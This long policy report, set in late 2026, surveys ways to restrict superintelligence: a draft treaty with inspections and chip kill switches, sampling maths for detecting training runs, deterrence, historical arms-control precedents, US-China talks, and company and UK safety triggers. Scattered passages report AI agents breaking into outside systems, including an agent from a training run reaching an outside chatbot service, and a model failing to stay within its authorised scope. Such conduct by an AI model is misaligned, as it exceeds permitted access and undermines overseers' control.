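Under the draft, a country that suspected another could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors into the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But an executive council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, though, and both governments would still have spies, satellites and informants. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

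If a country cheated, the council could order more monitoring, take away its chips or call for sanctions. These decisions also need unanimity, so they would work better against smaller countries than against the United States and China, which matter most. As a last resort, the draft would also let any member sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The United States or China would be unlikely to keep this promise after an attack on its own soil.

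A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. As an optional safeguard, the two powers could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips. The switches would make withdrawal much less dangerous, but a hacker who gained control of them could do enormous damage.

The paper acknowledges that its plan would give up some benefits of AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and give governments powers that they might abuse. It also says that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the plan.

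### Chips that report on themselves

Chips that reported on their own use would reduce the need for inspectors. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed adding a secure component to AI chips. The component could check that nobody had altered the chip's software, report some facts about the chip's use and stop it from working without a valid licence. They estimated that chips able to resist a government trying to cheat secretly would take two to five years to develop, and that weaker versions might take months. The MIRI draft found no significant progress by late 2025 and kept the longer estimate. Until such chips exist, any AI chips without inspectors on site would have to be switched off.

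Yonadav Shavit described a way to check training runs in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the whole run, and inspectors could repeat short parts of it to see whether they got the same fingerprints. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips.

Suppose that inspectors check one chip in every thousand, and that any chip used in a forbidden run would reveal it. If the run uses k chips, the chance of catching it is

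1 − 0.999ᵏ.

The chance that sampling chips will detect a run is about 95% if the run uses 2,900 chips, but only 25% if it uses 290. Three rounds of checks during the smaller run would raise the chance to 58%. Inspectors can therefore police large runs with little effort, and can catch more of the small ones by checking more often. But sampling works only for chips whose location they know, so it cannot replace the search for hidden clusters.

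### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now the Meta executive who warned in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving. The three argued that no great power would let a rival gain overwhelming superiority through AI. A threatened power would spy on the rival's project, then sabotage the training with cyberattacks, and finally threaten or attack the data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the great powers' situation.

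The main advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a signed agreement. Rivals don't have to trust each other either, but they must be able to see and damage each other's projects. The proposal calls for governments to make the threat more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

But deterrence requires a clear line, and progress in AI is gradual. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a project that doubles its pace of research could be heading for superintelligence or just for a better product. A government that acts too early may start a war over a harmless project, but waiting for certainty may leave it too late to act. Destroying a data centre also doesn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. And a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its work or move it underground, which would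 make it harder to monitor.

Unlike a ban, deterrence would also let companies keep building more powerful systems, even unsafe ones, as long as no rival government felt threatened enough to attack. The MIRI treaty depends on deterrence too, since the proposal describes the threat of force as central to making the treaty work. But the treaty would add agreed limits and inspectors, which should make a mistaken attack less likely. That is a good reason to prefer it if countries will sign. If they won't, deterrence may be the only option left.

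### What earlier bans can teach

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. Three years later, countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them completely. This is the best precedent for a national ban leading to an international one, but it also shows that countries may cheat afterwards. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Most other countries kept to the ban, probably in part because biological weapons are unpredictable and not very useful to armies that have better ones,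 but superintelligence would be much more tempting.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has done better at checking compliance. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest. According to the MIRI draft, inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, with some 1,400 cameras. They can do this because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to track. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The treaty is generally considered a success because only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many once feared. A superintelligence ban with the same record would be a failure if one uncontrolled system could kill everyone, as the ban's supporters believe.

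Chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. They are similarly scarce for a developer who needs 29,000 of them, though 290 are not hard to get. Unlike uranium, chips also have millions of harmless uses.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, succeeded for several reasons. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes instead. Richer countries paid poorer ones to switch. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made joining more profitable. Finally, scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 they noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there took action. The AI industry also has few important suppliers, and narrow AI might replace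 some of what people want from superintelligence, but a secret training run can't be detected by measuring chemicals in the air.

Human cloning shows that a ban can hold with hardly any international enforcement. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, though dozens of countries have their own laws. No one has credibly claimed to have cloned a baby, probably because few scientists want to try something so dangerous for the child, widely condemned and of little use. When He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, a different technique from cloning, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. That stopped him from continuing, but only after the babies were born. AI developers, by contrast, can expect billions of dollars and the admiration of many colleagues.

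These cases suggest that a ban works best when the product is not very useful, or when it depends on something scarce and people have a good substitute. Training above 10²⁶ operations meets the scarcity condition fairly well. Superintelligence meets none of these conditions reliably, because people expect it to be extremely useful and may one day need few chips to build it.

### Talks between the United States and China

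The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls these talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The name is misleading, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to AI. Neither government's statement mentions a limit on AI development.

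Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen later in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and Trump still opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

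Even the incident channel will take some work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggests including cases in which an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. The July attack on Hugging Face was one such case. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present.

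That is probably right for now, but arms control has often begun with modest measures. The MIRI draft lists hotlines between the two governments among the steps they could take immediately. It suggests that they later warn each other before large training runs, then test ways of checking how chips are used, and only then adopt limits. By December 2026, the two governments had agreed to build the hotline.

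### What middle powers could do

Other countries could act without waiting for the United States and China. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and members of the European Union to let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). LaForge and Orr hope these countries will agree on red lines before a June 2027 summit in Geneva. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a related call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. British supporters of a ban want their government to seek a similar coalition through the G20.

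Few companies would willingly give up so many customers, and the Montreal Protocol shows that trade restrictions can persuade reluctant countries to join. But refusing to buy a product doesn't stop anyone from building it. A company could train a superintelligence in the United States, use it internally and never apply to sell it in Japan or Brazil. The plan is therefore better suited to spreading audits than to enforcing a ban.

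Some of these countries have more influence over chips than over AI products. The chipmaking equipment company ASML is Dutch, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands and South Korea supplied only buyers who accepted inspections, they could affect AI development itself. But they would risk American retaliation and losing some of their most valuable exports, and China would have even more reason to make its own equipment.

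## What would have to be in place before a ban

No government could immediately enforce a worldwide ban, but each could start with domestic measures. People disagree about whether safeguards or a ban should come first. Warner wanted transparency, audits and built-in safety first, and thought governments might decide on a ban later. Supporters of an immediate halt would stop development first and write the rules afterwards. Others would agree in advance which test results lead to which restrictions, to avoid arguing about it after the results arrive.

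### Halting first

The main reason to halt first, as the Sanders-Casar bill would, is that audits may not be ready in time. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects it will take several years to build the evaluation methods and train the assessors. Current safeguards may not last that long. AISI's directors saw "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, as reported in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

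Suppose auditors need three years to learn how to judge a dangerous system, and companies could build one in two. A one-year halt would give auditors the extra year they need, whether it began now or 23 months from now. Starting later would let people use the models built in the meantime and let auditors practise on them, but officials would have to know when companies were a month away from building the dangerous system. Without good audits, they probably wouldn't. If companies needed only 18 months, a halt planned for month 23 would begin five months after one of them had built the system.

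Uncertainty about timing is therefore a reason to halt early, but it doesn't show how early. The same reasoning would have supported a halt in June 2023, when Warner gave his interview. A halt then would have deprived people of more than three years of useful models, including most of the systems on which auditors have learned to do their work.

A halt would also improve audits only if somebody used the time to work on them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues worry that a political backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. They are not certain that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they want the government to prepare now because their preferred way of slowing it would otherwise be impossible to carry out.

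### Gathering evidence first

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, would have officials test frontier models before Congress decides on anything stricter. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the testing programme. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part before release and hand over what officials asked for, including code, training data and model weights. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, far more than the state laws impose.

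Officials would attack the models as a determined criminal might, run some of the tests in secret and give each developer a report. The energy secretary would have to use the results to draw up a plan for permanent oversight and send it to Congress within 360 days of the bill becoming law.

This would give the federal government a legal right to examine the most powerful models, and officials would learn how to test them by doing it. But developers would only have to take part in the testing, so a bad result would not by itself block a release. The requirement also applies before release, which is too late for incidents like those of July 2026.

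The programme might also be slow. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the plan would be due in late February 2028, and Congress would then have to pass another law in a presidential election year. The government would also have to spend much more on testing. The Associated Press (2026) reports that the existing American testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

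A more basic weakness is that the bill doesn't specify what finding would justify a ban. Officials could find that a model deceives its testers in 2% of runs, and one senator would call that alarming while another called it reassuring. Without an agreed standard, both could ask for another year of tests.

Some supporters of a ban also want mandatory audits now. The Future of Life Institute signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies also signed it. The signatories called these measures the minimum they expected from a federal law, so a group can ask for audits and still support a ban.

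### Fixing the trigger in advance

A trigger is a rule of the form "if a model does X in test Y, its developer must do Z". Legislators who disagree about how likely a disaster is may still agree on what to do if a model copies itself out of a sealed computer. They can also agree before any company has billions of dollars at stake in the decision.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would set safeguards for AI in advance according to hazard, as biosafety rules do for laboratories. A laboratory that works with the Ebola virus, for example, has to meet the strictest of four biosafety levels, with sealed suits and a separate air supply. Under the proposal, federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with the safeguards that each level requires. The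 agencies would check the scale against real incidents, and independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards.

Under Fist and Khan's narrower scheme, the government would specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, officials would give it incentives to move people and computers from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. This would disrupt less than a halt, but incentives may not be enough if the company thinks it is about to win the race.

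OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and company president Greg Brockman, also proposed thresholds, a few hours after Amodei published his principles on 30 November. They wanted "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. They reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before a model crossed each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety techniques improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

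This puts the burden of proof where Warner's argument needs it. Coming from OpenAI, it is also a striking concession that people may need to limit superintelligence even if researchers solve alignment. The weak point is the measure. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ].

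Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token. If a model gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and usually falls smoothly as models improve, but it is hard to compare between companies because it depends on how each developer's software splits text into tokens. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, 2⁻²⁰⁰. If one developer's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, the perplexity is 4. If another's splits it into 80, the perplexity is about 5.7, although the models predict the passage equally well. A law that covered models with a perplexity below 5 would cover the first model but not the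 second.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity doesn't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Officials could make the figures comparable by choosing one secret set of texts and scoring whole passages instead of tokens. The scores still wouldn't reflect the gains from reasoning, and nobody knows which score corresponds to a loss of control.

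OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That is closer to what worries supporters of a ban, and officials could test it by planting misbehaviour in a model's records and measuring how much the monitors catch.

### How the companies' own triggers have worked

Companies have been setting their own triggers since 2023, so there is some evidence of how well they keep to them. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that Anthropic dropped the commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead publishes plans for improving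 safety and regular reports on risk.

Anthropic's change is understandable in a race, but the leading companies are so closely matched that the exception could apply most of the time. If several companies adopted it, each could use the others' progress to justify continuing, and none would have to stop.

Anthropic's policy has also included a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The 2025 version defined this as fitting two years of progress, at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024, into one year. The company estimated that effective training compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips, had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

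Whether Anthropic has reached that point is disputed. The company estimated its speed-up from AI at less than twofold, and METR later estimated the overall speed-up at about twofold. But METR compared benchmark scores rather than effective compute, and its baseline began in March 2024. If progress had already accelerated by then, the company may have passed the 2025 threshold by a wide margin, though a different baseline could put it back below the threshold.

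METR's estimate also had a wide range. When a threshold falls in the middle of such a range, a company and its critics can honestly disagree about whether the company has crossed it. A law could settle this by counting the threshold as crossed once the top of an independent evaluator's range reaches it. That would cause false alarms. Closer inspection after a false alarm would be a minor burden, but a long halt would be a serious one, which is a good reason to attach the harshest restrictions to results that are easier to verify.

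OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows what can happen when a company agrees that its model has crossed a cyber threshold. The company's framework requires safeguards for "Critical" capabilities during development as well as before release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused the internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. It classified Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

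The trigger worked to some extent. OpenAI admitted the result and restricted the product, and the controls also applied inside the company. But OpenAI itself judged whether those controls were good enough, and it had a product waiting to be released. Refusing customers' requests also does little about agents that break rules on their own. Within three weeks of the release, an agent in an OpenAI training run had got onto an outside chatbot service.

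Other pauses in 2026 had less to do with published thresholds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, describe several of the pauses discussed below.

| 2026 | What the company stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: two weeks of training to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run until 28 August | The Hugging Face incident and the need for stronger controls |
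| August | Anthropic: outside hacking evaluations, and its riskier training environments for several weeks | To improve security and alignment |
| September | OpenAI: other training, tests and tool use with its most capable models | Security incidents, including the agent that reached the chatbot |
| September | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
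| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

These decisions cost money, and they show that companies in a race do sometimes stop. The shelved release comes closest to a proper trigger, because a test result stopped it before it could harm customers. In most of the other cases, the companies acted after something had gone wrong, though Anthropic told TechCrunch that its November delay was unrelated to any security incident. The companies also chose when to stop and what conditions to meet before resuming. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

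Amodei hopes good practice will spread anyway. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says rivals then take more interest in those practices. This may well work for practices that require little sacrifice. thezvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race too. A rule that binds every company would avoid this problem, at least within one country.

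### Britain's plan

The UK has some of the world's best testers of frontier models, but no law requires anyone to give them access. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* pointed out in September 2026 that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block releases that pose unacceptable risks. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, is the MP behind the bill to ban superintelligence.

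A second parliamentary committee went into more detail on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. Officials have no statutory right of access to models.
3. No law requires independent verification of developers' safety claims.
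4. Controls on training, internal use and containment are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They don't have to report incidents.
7. Officials lack the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. Liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

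The committee heard developers promise not to release unsafe models, but it found that they used different thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discouraged staff from speaking up. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, using AISI's evidence.

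That division of labour is sensible. How much risk the public should bear is a political question, and it would be unfair to leave it to AISI's scientists. They would also find it harder to work with developers they could punish. The main limitation, as with a British ban, is that most frontier developers are abroad. A British regulator could keep them out of the British market, but it could pause little frontier training apart from Google DeepMind's work in London.

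Burnham set out the government's own position on 30 November, the day after the date on AISI's letter. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
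4. AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the companies would cooperate, given how much of METR's evidence Anthropic had redacted. Burnham replied that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed.

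The guardrails on transparency and independent checks are close to what Warner asked for in 2023. The guardrail on control describes a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee for superintelligence, and it doesn't make clear whether the user, the developer or the state would "step in". None of the four clearly gives an official the power to stop a training run, which is the most important difference between Burnham's list and the committee's.

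Burnham hopes that the G20 countries will agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also set up and will chair a cabinet committee on AI. He admitted that the world could not wait for the 2027 summit, and the business committee insisted that negotiations must not delay protection at home. The committee asked ministers to publish their aims for the G20 within three months, including an assessment of a possible treaty. A compact without the United States would leave out most frontier developers, and Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

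### Seven prerequisites

Most of these proposals share seven elements. The table covers whether a government would need each one before banning superintelligence, who already has it, and what is missing.

| Prerequisite | Needed before a ban? | Who has it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Yes | The EU and California use compute thresholds | A workable legal test for superintelligence |
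| Disclosure | Yes, for plans to train large models; public reports can wait | The EU and California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | A duty to give notice before training; any American federal duty |
| Access | Yes, if the ban depends on what a system can do | The European Commission by law; AISI and METR by consent | A legal right of access in the UK and the US |
| Independent checking | Not to begin a ban, but essential for lifting one | METR at Anthropic; the EU, with exceptions; Illinois from 2028 | A standard for judging whether people can control a model |
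| Incident reports | Not strictly, but triggers depend on them | The EU and California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Near misses that fall outside the legal definitions; any British duty on developers |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, because staff may be the only people who know of a secret project | The EU and California; Illinois from January 2027 | Protection across the US, and for staff outside safety roles |
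| Power to halt | Yes | The EU can have a model withdrawn from its market | Power over training and internal use |

A government needs much less to begin a temporary halt than to run a permanent ban. To stop the largest training runs for a year, American officials would need a compute threshold, notice of who planned to cross it, and the power to block those runs. The threshold would catch some harmless models, but that might be tolerable for a year. A permanent ban on superintelligence also needs a definition that a court can apply and inspectors who can examine what a system can do.

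Ending a conditional ban is even harder, because someone would have to show that a superintelligence would stay under control, and auditors cannot yet show that even for some current models. People who want to halt first are therefore right that development can stop before audits mature. But if nobody improves the audits during the halt, there will be no good way to end it.

Incident reports deserve more weight than they have in the table, because they are how officials would find out that a trigger was set in the wrong place. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, ten House members from both parties wrote in September that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting" by the companies. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it is aimed at providers of essential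 services, data centres and managed IT. It would not necessarily require a developer to report that its own agents had attacked somebody.

Besides the seven, a ban would require officials to know where the chips are and developers to protect their models' weights, because someone who stole the weights could keep improving the model after its developer had obeyed an order to stop. At the end of November, Congress was negotiating whether to include several chip measures that Amodei supports, such as closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, in a defence bill it had to pass by the end of the year.

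The new Congress could put some of the remaining safeguards in place. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, podcast host Rob Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress and "kill switches" could win enough votes in both parties to survive a veto. He also thinks Congress could require companies to secure their model weights before they train more powerful models. These predictions are tentative, and Congress looks much less likely to pass a general power to halt development over a veto while Trump opposes binding rules. Officials may therefore get better information about dangerous systems well before they get the power to stop them.
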